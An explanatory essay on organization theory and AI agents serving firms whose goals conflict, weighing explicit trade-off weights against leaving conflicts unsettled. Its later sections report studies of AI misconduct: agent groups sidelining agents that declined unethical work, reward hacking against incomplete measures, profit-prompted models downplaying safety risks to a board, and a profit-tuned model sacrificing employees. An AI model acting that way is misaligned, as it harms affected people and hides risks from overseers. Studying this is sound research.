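# AI agents in organizations with conflicting goals: what the "intended objective" can mean and who settles it

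## How organizations act on goals they have not reconciled

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems pursue the objectives that people intend for them. An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions towards a task with little step-by-step direction, and its *principal* is the person or body on whose behalf it acts. Many organizations have goals they have not reconciled, whereas accounts of alignment usually assume a principal who wants something definite, so that the difficulty lies in conveying it to the system. In a manufacturing company, the sales staff want more orders, the credit staff want fewer unpaid invoices and the factory staff want a stable schedule, and often nobody has decided how to trade these goals off. Organization theorists have held since the early 1960s that this is the ordinary condition of firms and public agencies, and have described in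 some detail how such bodies act anyway. An AI agent working for such an organization has no agreed objective to pursue. Proposals for what it should serve instead range from an objective that the organization settles in advance to no single objective at all.

The alignment literature sometimes discusses organizations. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), a paper on whose goals AI systems should follow, counts organizations and governments as agents because it is useful to describe them as pursuing goals. It represents goals as a preference ordering, a ranking of outcomes by how much the agent values them, as is common in social science. The paper warns that such an ordering can oversimplify human behavior by leaving out subgoals, competing goals and constraints. An ordering leaves out even more in an organization, where the competing goals belong to different people, who answer to different bosses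 and keep different records.

### The firm as a coalition

The textbook firm of mid-century economics had one decision maker, the entrepreneur, and one goal, profit. Richard Cyert, an economist, and James March, a political scientist, who worked together from the 1950s at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, instead described the firm as a political coalition. March set out the idea in a 1962 paper, "The Business Firm as a Political Coalition", and the two developed it in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). A later retrospective, *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm—40 Years and Counting*, places the book among the most influential management books of all time.

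A coalition in their sense includes everyone whose cooperation the firm needs, from managers and workers to shareholders and suppliers. Each joins for private reasons and stays as long as membership is worthwhile. The idea goes back to Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who wrote in 1938 about the inducements that keep people contributing to an organization. Their Carnegie colleague Herbert Simon (1978) noted in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, that the whole surplus goes to the owners in standard theory, whereas Barnard's version requires only that there be a surplus and leaves room for the participants to bargain over it.

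The bargaining also produces the organization's goals. Cyert and March started from "side payments", the payments that hold a coalition together. Some are money, but many are promises about policy. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes their view that side payments "represent the central process of goal specification". Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins a working majority of the faculty by promising to favor strategy and organization studies over finance and accounting. The promise wins support and also becomes one of the school's goals. March therefore sees the executive as a broker, who cannot use side payments to end the conflict by getting everyone to accept one higher goal. Cyert and March had the impression that most managers spend much more time and energy managing their own coalition than dealing with the outside world.

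Nothing in this process makes the promises consistent. The broker makes them at different times to different people, and each recipient has reason to check only the promise made to them. Augier, in *Cyert, March, and the Carnegie School*, adds that the firm's past experience survives in standard operating procedures, which staff reuse whenever a familiar problem comes up, so old bargains can outlast the circumstances that produced them. Cyert and March conclude, "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not", a claim some philosophers reject.

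Parts of an organization can clash even when their interests don't seem to conflict. In 1934 and 1935 Simon studied the public playgrounds of Milwaukee, which the school board and the city's public works department ran jointly. The heads of the two agencies appeared to agree on the recreation program's objectives and did not seem to be competing for territory, yet they quarreled continually over how to divide the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising play. According to textbook economics, they should have shifted money from one use to the other until the last dollar did equal good in both. Simon concluded that they could not do this because nobody had a measure of how much good a dollar did in either use, and the two managers' rough notions of it were incompatible. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green oasis in a gray city, while the recreation administrator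 saw it as a place where children could play together with adult help. Goodwill alone would not have settled the disagreement, because their shared objective was too vague to show which use of the money served it better.

Cyert and March coined the term *quasi-resolution of conflict* for the ways organizations keep acting while their goals still conflict. *Content and process* (2023), a review of research on conflict and decision making in organizations, quotes their remark that these procedures "do not reduce all goals to a common dimension". Organizations rely mainly on four of them: local rationality, acceptable-level decision rules, sequential attention and organizational slack.

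### Three policies for taking orders

Suppose a manufacturer must choose the terms on which it accepts orders. Policy A gives customers open credit. Policy B promises rush delivery to customers who pay in advance. Policy C offers fixed delivery slots with ordinary credit checks. Sales cares about growth. Credit cares about bad debt, the share of sales that customers never pay for. Production cares about how many times a month it must change the factory schedule. Each department has an *aspiration level*, the result that counts as good enough for its goal. When a result falls short of that level, a search for a remedy begins. The figures are fictitious.

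| | Sales growth | Bad debt | Schedule changes per month | Level missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A: open credit | 12% | 4% | 5 | Bad debt |
| Policy B: rush delivery for prepayment | 8% | 1% | 9 | Schedule changes |
| Policy C: fixed delivery slots, ordinary credit checks | 3% | 2% | 2 | Sales growth |
| *Department that cares* | Sales | Credit | Production | |
| *Aspiration level* | at least 5% | at most 3% | at most 6 | |

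Each policy misses exactly one of the three levels. A brings in the most business but also attracts customers who do not pay. B gets its money early, but its rush orders disrupt the schedule. C suits the factory and the credit office but yields only 3% growth. If the growth level were lowered from 5% to 3%, C would meet all three.

### Four devices for acting without agreement

Organizations divide their goals among departments along with the work. Under *local rationality*, each department solves for its own goal as if it were the whole problem. For example, Sales draws up offers, Credit sets each customer's credit limit, and Production plans the week, and each department is responsible for one figure.

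The division into departments also affects what people notice. Simon and his colleague Dearborn compared how executives read the same business case. Sales and accounting executives mostly found a sales problem in it, while manufacturing executives found a problem of internal organization. *Putting the individual in the context of the organization* extends the point to the marketing manager, the production engineer and the chief financial officer, who each see the world differently. Departments also influence what their colleagues learn. Cyert and March expected people to slant the information they pass on when a decision depends on it, and recipients to correct for the slant, so even the figures that reach the top of a firm may be chosen to gain an advantage in bargaining.

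As long as each department's decisions affect only that department, nobody has to compare bad debt with schedule changes. *Content and process* describes a study of Motorola, where two units with different technologies competed for the same customers and corporate resources. The company separated them, and each could then concentrate on its own technology. Separation stops working when a single decision changes every department's figure. Order terms are such a decision, because the manufacturer cannot give Sales policy A and Production policy C.

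Cyert and March described organizations making joint decisions by an *acceptable-level decision rule*, which accepts any option that meets every aspiration level, whether or not a better one exists. Simon called the underlying habit *satisficing*. The decision maker forms an idea of how good an option ought to be, examines options as they turn up, and takes the first that is good enough. Organizations express these levels as numbers that their accounting systems can track, and *Structuring the situation* explains that they base them on their own past results or on what their peers achieve. The levels change with experience, and Simon noted that they rise where good options are plentiful and fall in harsher surroundings. Satisficing reduces conflict because an option that three departments can accept is easier to find than one that all three consider best, and because a department that has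 reached its level has less reason to fight.

None of the manufacturer's three policies meets all the present levels. The firm can look for a fourth, perhaps one that offers open credit only to long-standing customers, or a department can relax its level. After a lean year Sales may come to accept 3% growth, and the firm can then adopt C without anyone having said how many schedule changes a point of growth is worth. The choice of policy depends on which department relaxes its level. If Credit had accepted bad debt of 4%, the firm would have adopted A, and if Production had accepted nine changes a month, it would have adopted B. The conflict also remains open, since Sales can raise its level again when business picks up. *Settling* the conflict would mean fixing, openly or in effect, how the goals trade off against one another. A settlement is premature when people with a stake in it have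 not agreed to it.

An organization can also deal with conflicting goals one after another instead of weighing them together, which is called *sequential attention*. It works on a goal that has fallen short until the result is above its target level, then turns to whichever goal has slipped in the meantime. Suppose the manufacturer starts with policy A. Bad debt reaches 4%, Credit complains, and management switches to B, the policy with the least bad debt. The factory now changes its schedule nine times a month, Production complains, and management switches to C, the policy with the fewest changes. Growth then drops to 3%, Sales complains, and management returns to A, the policy with the most growth.

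Each step in that sequence addresses a real problem, but the firm ends up where it began. No fixed ranking of the three policies fits the record, because B would have to rank above A, C above B, and A above C. Anyone inferring the firm's objective from its past decisions would get a different answer depending on which decision they looked at. Still, each department has had its turn, and nobody has had to defend a judgment about how much schedule disruption is acceptable to reduce unpaid invoices.

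Researchers have tested sequential attention more directly than most of the theory. According to the review *Content and process*, studies by Greve and by Stevens and colleagues found that firms react to a shortfall on a lower-priority goal only when a higher-priority goal is going well. Airlines fit this pattern less well. Gaba and Greve studied how airlines weigh safety against profit when they decide on fleet changes, where replacing an aircraft model with a poor safety record costs money. They found that low profitability made airlines respond more strongly to safety problems. Their explanation is that managers who fear for the company prioritize the goal its survival seems to depend on, and an accident could put an airline out of business. The review also criticizes research on sequential attention for assuming that the order of priority is stable and uncontested, although that order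 is one of the things members of a coalition fight about.

Spare money and capacity can keep conflicting goals from causing a fight. *Organizational slack* is the resources an organization has beyond what it needs to keep everyone cooperating, such as wages higher than people would have accepted, prices lower than customers would have paid, or machines that stand idle part of the week. Cyert and March held that nobody creates slack deliberately. It builds up in good times, as bargaining absorbs the excess, and serves as a reserve in bad times. If the manufacturer kept a spare production line, Production might tolerate nine schedule changes a month because they caused so little trouble, and B would pass. A reserve against unpaid invoices could likewise allow A to pass.

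In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) describe slack, or spare resources, as essentially a substitute for shared techniques and values. Many economists regard the same resources as inefficiency. Simon pointed out that a firm with slack may operate far from any optimum. An outsider therefore cannot predict the firm's behavior from its situation alone and has to know how it makes decisions.

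### A goal as a set of constraints

Simon nonetheless kept the idea of an organizational goal. According to the summary in *Content and process*, his 1964 article on the concept argued that the goal of an action need not be unitary and may emerge from a series of demands that the action must satisfy. On this reading, the manufacturer's goal is the whole list: growth of at least 5%, bad debt of at most 3%, and no more than six schedule changes a month. The three have the same standing as tests of a policy, though a sales manager drafting new order terms will probably see growth as the goal and the other two as limits on it. A credit manager who starts from a plan to cut bad debt will see growth as the limit.

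Unlike a ranking, a list of constraints gives people no basis for choosing among several policies that pass, so the one that somebody happens to propose first may win. It also doesn't help them find the least bad policy when none passes, as with A, B and C. A list appeals to a coalition because its members can agree on the constraints while agreeing on little else. Gibbons reads Simon as mainly concerned with the limits of human reasoning and March as mainly concerned with conflicts of interest. Either problem can lead people to fall back on a list of constraints, because they cannot calculate the best policy or because they would never accept each other's idea of it.

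Constraints and aspiration levels still assume that participants know roughly what they want. Cohen and colleagues dropped that assumption for what they called organized anarchies, mainly universities, where preferences are inconsistent or ill-defined, members do not understand how the organization produces its results, and people drift in and out of decisions. In their *garbage can model*, a decision results when four fairly independent streams happen to meet: problems, solutions, participants, and occasions on which somebody has to decide something. At a meeting about a new appointment, for example, staff may air an old grievance and an enthusiast may promote a computer system. They simulated 324 situations, each with ten choices to make and twenty problems to solve. On average, the simulated organization made all but one of its choices but left 12.3 problems unsolved. Only about 40% of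 the choices resolved any problem. The rest were made by "oversight", quickly and before existing problems had become attached to them, or by "flight", after the problems had moved to another choice. Important choices resolved problems less often than unimportant ones. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions, which were drawn largely from seven studies of universities, and do not measure any real university. Cohen and colleagues expected the model to describe part of what almost any organization does, but never all of it.

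### Objective functions, optimizers and language-model agents

Engineers and economists often express a goal in a form that none of the four devices supplies. An *objective function* is a rule that gives every outcome one score, so that anyone who applies it can rank any two outcomes. A simple one for the manufacturer would start from the growth figure, subtract the bad debt figure multiplied by some number *a*, and subtract the schedule changes multiplied by some number *b*:

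score = growth − *a* × bad debt − *b* × schedule changes

The numbers *a* and *b* are *trade-off weights*, which set how much each goal counts relative to the others in the single score. When both are 1, policy A scores 12 − 4 − 5 = 3, but other weights can make a different policy win.

| Weight on bad debt (*a*) | Weight on schedule changes (*b*) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Highest |
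|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 | −1 | A |
| 3 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 | −4 | B |
| 2 | 2 | −6 | −12 | −5 | C |

The rows all use the same facts about the policies and differ only in the weights, which Sales, Credit and Production have never agreed on.

An *optimizer* is a system that picks whatever scores highest on a stated or learned objective. The theory of rational choice long described people and firms as optimizers, and Simon spent much of his career studying how much this requires of them. He observed in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that such models take as given, among other things, the set of options and the relationships that determine each option's payoff. By the time of his Nobel lecture, his list of requirements had become formidable: the decision maker must know every option, be able to compute the results of each, be certain how they will value those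 results now and later, and have one consistent measure for comparing even very different results.

In practice, people who optimize get around these demands by simplifying the problem. Simon described working with three colleagues on how a company should balance steady production and employment against the cost of holding stock. They assumed that all the costs followed quadratic curves, which made the best rule easy to compute. The rule was optimal for the simplified company but at best satisfactory for the real one. The trade-off between steady production and low stocks was already built into the cost curves before the rule was computed.

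Most of today's AI agents run on large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. They only partly fit the description of an optimizer. Training is optimization in the full sense, because the *vendor*, the company that trains the model, adjusts it over many rounds so that its output scores better. But the finished model does not necessarily pursue that score, or any other single quantity, when it is used. It takes instructions in ordinary language from the *deployer*, the organization that configures it, and from the *user*, the person who gives it tasks. It then produces a plan, calls a piece of software, reads the result and continues. It usually has no explicit formula for ranking its options, and it generates only a few of the possible ones. The instructions may conflict, or call for something that the vendor trained the model to refuse.

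A system that only maximized the goal in its instructions would have no reason to refuse a task, so an agent that refuses is not behaving like such a system. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compares single agents with groups of agents that email each other their work, on consultancy and software tasks. The single agents refused more often. In the groups, one agent drafted a proposal and others with different specializations improved it. When some agents declined to take part, the rest stopped emailing them and carried on. The groups' solutions scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics, even though the individual agents were ethics-aligned. These scores measure what the agents proposed, so they are only indirect evidence about whether anything inside the agents works like an objective function. They do suggest that the setup around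 a model affects how strongly the whole system pursues its stated goal.

A deployer can strengthen that push deliberately. Suppose the manufacturer puts an agent in charge of order terms, tells it to raise sales growth, and has it try hundreds of variations and keep whichever raises growth most. The agent and this procedure together form an optimizer with sales growth as its objective function. They would select policy A from the three in the table, and neither the unpaid invoices nor the schedule changes would count against it.

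## The case for settling the objective before an agent is deployed

The manufacturer could prevent this by deciding, before deploying the agent, how much unpaid invoices and schedule changes count against sales growth. The three departments, or whoever has authority over them, would set these weights, and the agent would pursue the resulting score. People who take this view see an unreconciled conflict as unfinished management work, and they want it resolved before an agent acts for the firm.

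### The argument for a single score

The best-known defense of this position comes from finance and predates today's AI agents. Jensen (2001), in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, argues that it is logically impossible to maximize in more than one dimension, so purposeful behavior requires a single-valued objective function. A manager told to raise growth and reduce bad debt can follow both instructions as long as some change would improve both. But the instructions give no basis for choosing between policy A, which has the most growth, and policy B, which has the least bad debt.

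Jensen uses this argument against stakeholder theory, the view that managers should serve everyone with a stake in the firm. Without a rule for trading one group's interests off against another's, managers can defend almost any decision by pointing to whoever gained from it. If they choose A, they can cite the sales figures, and if they choose C, they can cite calm in the factory. Nobody can hold them accountable, because nobody can show that they did badly. Jensen would have managers maximize the firm's total market value. He holds that society is best off when every firm does this, provided there are no monopolies or externalities (effects on outsiders that prices leave out).

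A firm can accept that it needs a single score but reject market value as the measure. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *We Need to Move Beyond Profit Maximization to Plural Business Purposes* (2024) objects that firms serve purposes besides profit, and that not all of these reduce to profit. A firm that agrees could still give each purpose a weight and add them up. Jensen's claim that purposeful behavior requires a single objective is more doubtful, since Simon's satisficing managers act purposefully without maximizing anything. But an agent that tries hundreds of order terms and keeps the best one needs a rule for which is best, and if the firm does not choose the rule, it will come from the wording of a prompt or the vendor's training. If delegation forces a choice of weights anyway, as Diane Coyle and Adrian Weller have argued, the firm does better to make that choice knowingly.

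Some designers of AI agents already assume a single ranking. In *ARCANE* (2025), a framework for teams of agents, a manager agent learns what a stakeholder wants and directs worker agents accordingly. The framework explicitly assumes that the stakeholder's preferences are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two results, the stakeholder either prefers one or values them equally. They are transitive if a stakeholder who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. The manufacturer that moved from A to B, from B to C and back to A would violate transitivity, so it would have to make its preferences consistent before such a team could serve it.

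An organization that can define what it wants from agents may not need to untangle its own processes before deploying them, though companies tend to assume they must. Ethan Mollick, a management professor, considers this possibility in *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can* (2025), an essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing. He describes a study by Ruthanne Huising in which employees mapped what their company actually did and found whole processes whose output nobody used. He also cites the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, that general learning methods with enough computing power have repeatedly beaten systems built on human expertise. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess by playing against itself and needed no human strategy. By analogy, a firm might define what a good sales report looks like, train agents to produce one, and let them find their own way through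 the firm's processes. Mollick leaves the question open, and allows that organizations may be too intricate for agents that do not understand how they work.

Chess has an agreed definition of winning, and a sales report often has a reader who can judge it. But three parties judge order terms, and each would call a different policy good. In the optimistic case, agents will take over much of the work of coping with messy processes, but management will still have to define success.

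### Training a firm's priorities into a model

Foster and Rawski, in *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, write such a definition as a formula and test whether a language model can learn it. They invent a firm whose AI manager sets output (and with it the price), wages, and spending on benefits to society such as environmental projects. Each decision affects four groups, and they define the welfare of each exactly:

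- Shareholders receive the profit.
- Employees receive the part of their pay that exceeds the lowest wage they would have accepted.
- Consumers gain the difference between what they would have paid and what they do pay.
- Society gains the outside benefits that the firm chooses to provide.

A higher wage simply moves money from shareholders to employees, while a change in output can affect all four groups. To combine the four measures, Foster and Rawski use what economists call a constant-elasticity-of-substitution utility function:

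U = (θ₁W₁^ρ + θ₂W₂^ρ + θ₃W₃^ρ + θ₄W₄^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Each W is one group's welfare and each θ is that group's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The substitution parameter ρ sets how easily a gain for one group makes up for a loss to another. When ρ is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum, so with two equally weighted groups, giving each 50 scores 50, and so does giving one 100 and the other nothing. When ρ is 0.5, the even split still scores 50 but the uneven split scores only 25. As ρ falls without limit, the score comes to depend only on the worst-off group. A firm that uses the formula therefore has to decide how much unevenness to tolerate as well as how much weight to give each group.

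The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and 1,000 invented scenarios. Each scenario offered two to five options and gave each option's dollar result for every group. Foster and Rawski estimated the weights and the value of ρ that would make the model's choices most likely. They first gave the model no information about the organization, to find its native preferences. They then added a prompt that described an industry and a strategic objective typical of a profit-maximizing firm, a "symmetric" firm that values all four groups, or a non-profit. Finally, they fine-tuned the model (trained it further) to produce one version for each type of firm. For each version, they used the formula to calculate the best option in 10,000 scenarios. The training rewarded answers that argued for that option over answers that argued for another.

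| Condition | Shareholders | Employees | Consumers | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 0.339 | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.151 |
| Profit-maximizing, prompted | 0.573 | 0.414 | 0.001 | 0.012 |
| Profit-maximizing, fine-tuned | 0.730 (1.00) | 0.268 (0) | 0.001 (0) | 0.001 (0) |
| Symmetric, prompted | 0.340 | 0.422 | 0.114 | 0.124 |
| Symmetric, fine-tuned | 0.226 (0.25) | 0.287 (0.25) | 0.310 (0.25) | 0.177 (0.25) |
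| Non-profit, prompted | 0.301 | 0.348 | 0.162 | 0.189 |
| Non-profit, fine-tuned | 0.138 (0) | 0.240 (0.40) | 0.352 (0.40) | 0.270 (0.20) |

*Estimated weights, with the target of the training in parentheses.*

With no context, the model favored employees and shareholders over consumers and society. The profit prompt increased the weight on shareholders but did not reduce the weight on employees, which rose slightly, within the margin of error, even though the paper's sample prompt asks the model to explain why shareholder returns should always come first. Foster describes the same resistance in an article from Ivey Business School, where both researchers work. Agents told to maximize shareholder profit declined to offer the lowest wage employees would accept, saying that paying so little would be unethical.

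Fine-tuning came closer to the targets than prompting did. Its total error across the four groups was about a third smaller for the two more lopsided types of firm and almost two thirds smaller for the symmetric one. But Foster and Rawski had predicted that the estimated weights would be statistically indistinguishable from the targets, and eight of the twelve differed significantly. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) also supports the idea that training can install a stated objective. In that paper, agents fine-tuned on utility functions from economics followed them more closely than untrained agents, which tended either to cooperate too much or to pursue their own interest with little regard for morality.

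The comparison somewhat understates what prompting can do, because the prompts described a type of firm but never gave the model the formula. A stronger agent with the formula in its instructions could calculate the scores. The experiments still show that a general description of a firm's purpose leaves a model's existing preferences largely unchanged.

Fine-tuning also changed behavior outside the business decisions. Foster and Rawski gave each version a dilemma in which a runaway trolley would destroy $10,000 of shareholder profit unless the model diverted it onto two poorly performing employees. The profit-maximizing version sacrificed the employees in all 20 trials, and the other versions never did. It also scored higher than the original model on psychopathy in a personality questionnaire, although the questionnaire was written for people. Foster therefore advises firms that fine-tune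 a model to keep the original for comparison. He also advises them to check which preferences a model already has, and to codify their own values before they configure any tools. He says most firms have not done this. Foster and Rawski acknowledge that their method requires leaders who can state coherent priorities in advance, whereas priorities in organizations often emerge from disputes.

### Weights for the order terms

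Suppose the manufacturer takes the advice. It first puts its three goals on a common scale. On each goal, the worst of the three policies scores 0, the best scores 1, and the third gets a score proportional to where it falls between them.

| | Sales growth | Bad debt | Schedule changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A: open credit | 1 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Policy B: rush delivery for prepayment | 0.56 | 1 | 0 |
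| Policy C: fixed delivery slots, ordinary credit checks | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |

With a weight of 0.5 on growth and 0.25 on each of the other two goals, policy A's total is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.57 = 0.64.

| Weights favor | Growth / bad debt / schedule | A | B | C | Agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.5 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.42 | A |
| Credit | 0.25 / 0.5 / 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.58 | B |
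| Production | 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.67 | C |

Choosing the weights therefore settles the decision and leaves the agent only arithmetic. Equal weights are not a neutral way out, because the option they select depends on the scale. On this scale they select C, with 0.56 against 0.52 for each of the others, but when the manufacturer applied equal weights to the raw figures, A came first.

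The weights do make a vague disagreement precise. Cutting bad debt by one percentage point is worth 1.5 points of growth under the set that favors Sales and 6 points under the set that favors Credit. The departments may never have compared these figures, and accounting records on what unpaid invoices cost the firm could show that one of the figures is unreasonable.

### Bargaining over the weights

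A coalition that bargains over policies will bargain over weights too. Each department can work out which weights produce the policy it already wanted and ask for those. Stating the weights may even make agreement harder. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 article, borrows a distinction between official goals, which are vague enough to offend nobody, and operative goals, which specify where the money will come from and what other goals an organization will ignore. Operative goals are more useful but less widely accepted, and Kerr observes that voters punish politicians who state them. All three departments can sign an official goal such as "We value growth, sound credit and a stable factory", but Production may refuse an operative goal such as a weight of 0.25 on schedule changes. The firm could use a voting rule to combine the departments'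 own rankings, but the departments would then have to agree on the rule.

Weights that people agree on in the abstract can also fail when applied to a particular case. Suppose the manufacturer has adopted the weights that favor Credit, and someone adds a policy D, which extends open credit even to customers who already owe money. D has the same growth and schedule changes as A but 20% bad debt, so nobody would choose it. Yet it widens the range of the bad-debt scale so much that A's 4% now scores almost as well as B's 1%. With the same weights, A scores 0.81, C 0.72 and B 0.64, so adding D has moved A from last place to first, even though A is the credit department's least favorite of the original three policies.

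The firm can prevent this reversal by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, but it cannot foresee every case in which its weights will seem wrong. An extra percentage point of bad debt may be tolerable when the rate is 2% and dangerous when it is 10% and unpaid invoices threaten the firm's survival, but a weighted sum penalizes both equally. *Fair Agents* (2026), on agents that make recommendations on behalf of several parties, makes the related criticism that existing methods assume stakeholders can state their values clearly as fixed policies. It adds that eliciting, checking and refining those values has received little attention.

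### Goals that nobody wrote down

Some goals never receive a weight because nobody thought of them or nobody could measure them. Kerr's article collects cases in which organizations reward one thing while hoping for another. An insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained but overpaid customers usually didn't, so new employees soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr blames such failures partly on managers' fascination with simple, quantifiable standards. These standards work in predictable parts of an organization but tend to displace the real goal elsewhere.

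*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. For example, a homeowner can measure whether a remodeling contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, without which the job is worth nothing. Any bonus for timeliness makes the contractor put all effort into timeliness. Without a bonus, the contractor still does some work willingly and is happy to divide it as the owner prefers. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage, even though the owner could reward punctuality. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be on other tasks that compete for the same attention.

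*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this result to AI agents that score well on a measure without doing what their designers wanted. An agent optimizing a formula is like the contractor with a bonus. The manufacturer's formula omits the loyalty of long-standing customers, for instance, so an agent could raise its score by making them all pay in advance. If loyalty matters enough, the theory implies it is better to put less pressure on the three measured goals, and a carefully settled formula could do more harm than a loose instruction.

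An agent can give less weight to a goal in its instructions when another goal is named as the primary objective. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight language models from 2025 as financial assistants at a fictional maker of cleaning products. The models read reports with ambiguous warning signs, such as a rising number of workplace accidents that the safety coordinator played down. Every prompt included a policy of reporting safety trends to the board if they suggested a systemic risk. Across 3,600 trials, adding a short paragraph that made profitability the primary objective reduced how often the models recommended telling the board from 74.4% to 60.5%, even though the paragraph also warned against missing serious risks. The effect varied widely between models, and three of the eight barely changed in how readily they dismissed the risks.

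In a follow-up with four models, So compared different wordings of the objective. An instruction to pursue profit alone increased risk-dismissing judgments by 8.3 percentage points. Asking for both profit and safety increased them by 6.4 points, though this increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Asking for safety alone had almost no effect. These results suggest that a firm needs to do more than name a second goal beside the first to protect it. If an instruction lists two goals without saying how to trade them off, the model has to decide, which gives some support to advocates of explicit weights.

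Their main reply to all these objections is that people can contest and revise a weight they can see. The agent told to raise sales growth also had weights, 1 for growth and 0 for everything else, but nobody had written them down as weights or had reason to defend them. In Foster and Rawski's example, an AI scheduling system harms employees' work-life balance, and managers could trace the harm to the weights in the formula and involve the employees in adjusting them. On this account, the first weights need not be right, and the credit manager who finds that a point of bad debt counts for only 1.5 points of growth at least knows which weight to challenge.

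The reply works only if the agent acts on the weights set on paper. The profit-maximizing model in the experiments had an official weight of 1.00 on shareholders but behaved as if it were 0.730. A firm can detect such a gap by estimating the weights from the agent's choices, as Foster and Rawski did, but the estimate covers only the goals someone thought to include.

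## The case for leaving the conflict unsettled

Advocates of explicit weights treat an unsettled conflict as a defect. Other writers, mostly in organization theory but also in law and communication research, argue that such a conflict can be useful and that a firm loses something by settling it. In their view, Sales, Credit and Production can go on setting order terms without agreeing on what a schedule change is worth, and introducing an AI agent is a poor reason to make them agree.

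### Agreeing on a case without agreeing on reasons

In the mid-1990s the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described what he called *incompletely theorized agreements*, in which people agree on what to do in a particular case but disagree about the principle behind it. One person wants to protect an endangered species out of duty to nature, another because an ecosystem depends on it, and a third because it might one day yield a medicine. All three can support the same law. Sunstein was thinking mainly of judges, who have to decide cases together for years without the time or common ground to agree on a theory. He thought these agreements benefit the losing side, because it loses only the case at hand. A ruling based on a complete theory would also reject its deeper convictions, and would probably decide many later cases against it.

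The manufacturer's departments can work in the same way. Suppose a long-standing customer asks for open credit on a large order, to be delivered in a quiet month. Sales wants the revenue, Credit knows that this customer pays its bills, and Production has idle machines. They approve the order for three different reasons, without discussing how much weight each department's goal should get. If the firm had instead adopted the weights that favor Credit, Sales would know that it would lose most close cases. Members of the coalition could also see from published weights exactly how little their goals count, which may make staying less worthwhile. But case-by-case agreement requires a result that everyone can accept, and none of the three policies in the manufacturer's table meets that requirement.

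Where no such result exists, people can sometimes cooperate by agreeing on wording that each of them reads differently. Eric Eisenberg, a communication scholar, argued in a 1984 article on ambiguity as a strategy that members of organizations often have good reasons to be unclear. If the manufacturer declares that it "treats customers responsibly", Sales can take this to mean quick delivery, and Credit can take it to mean lending customers no more than they can repay. Eisenberg called the outcome "unified diversity". He also argued that vague wording makes change easier, because an organization can alter what it does without publicly taking back what it said. The official goals that Kerr contrasted with operative ones serve this purpose, so replacing them with numbers has a drawback that advocates of weights tend to leave out.

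### Discovering goals by acting

Setting weights in advance assumes that the firm already knows its goals. March came to doubt this after he left Carnegie for California, and he proposed a "technology of foolishness" to complement reasoned choice. *Carnegie Goes to California* (Beckman, 2021) explains that, in this view, people discover some of their goals by making choices, so each decision also tests a guess about what they want. March recommended playfulness, a temporary release from the usual rules, and wrote that we can "treat action as a way of creating more interesting goals". If the manufacturer tries policy B for three months, its oldest customers may take offense at having to pay in advance. The firm might realize only then how much it values their loyalty, a goal no department had listed.

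A firm learns from a trial only if someone is looking at the right result. In *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation*, Levinthal (2021) warns that running many different experiments matters little if the organization has only one criterion for deciding which survive. A manufacturer that judged every trial by sales growth would keep returning to policy A. If three departments each watch their own figure, it already has three criteria for judging trials.

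Conflicting goals may also widen the range of options. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, describe a 1984 model by Michael Cohen in which managers who pursued their own subunits' goals outperformed managers who all pursued the organization's overall goal. An option that satisfies every preference at once is hard to find, so the managers with the overall goal proposed similar options. The subunits' proposals varied more, and the better ones more than made up for mistakes in choosing among them.

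When results conflict, however, people have to decide what the results mean. In the standard Carnegie account of learning, an organization records each result as a success or failure against a goal. Levinthal and Rerup (2021), in *The Plural of Goal*, point out that a result can be a success on one goal and a failure on another, which makes interpretation a central part of learning. If three months of policy B cut bad debt to 1% but raise schedule changes to nine, the firm cannot tell from those figures whether B worked. The departments have to argue about it, and they may work out what they think the firm is for as they do. They may also use the ambiguity to avoid learning anything. Research reviewed in *Structuring the situation* shows that decision makers with several goals can choose a flattering interpretation of their results and do nothing, even when performance is poor enough to call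 for a change. Jensen's complaint about managers who can always point to whoever gained applies here too.

### Giving each policy its turn

The firm can avoid some of these arguments by giving each department what it wants for part of the year. No single policy in the table meets all three aspiration levels, but the levels may not have to hold in every month. Suppose the manufacturer spends equal time on A, B and C, and each policy produces its usual figures while it is in force. The averages are then:

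- sales growth: (12 + 8 + 3) / 3 = 7.7%
- bad debt: (4 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 2.3%
- schedule changes: (5 + 9 + 2) / 3 = 5.3 a month

The rotation from A to B to C and back to A therefore meets all three levels (at least 5%, at most 3% and at most six), although it had looked like a failure to decide.

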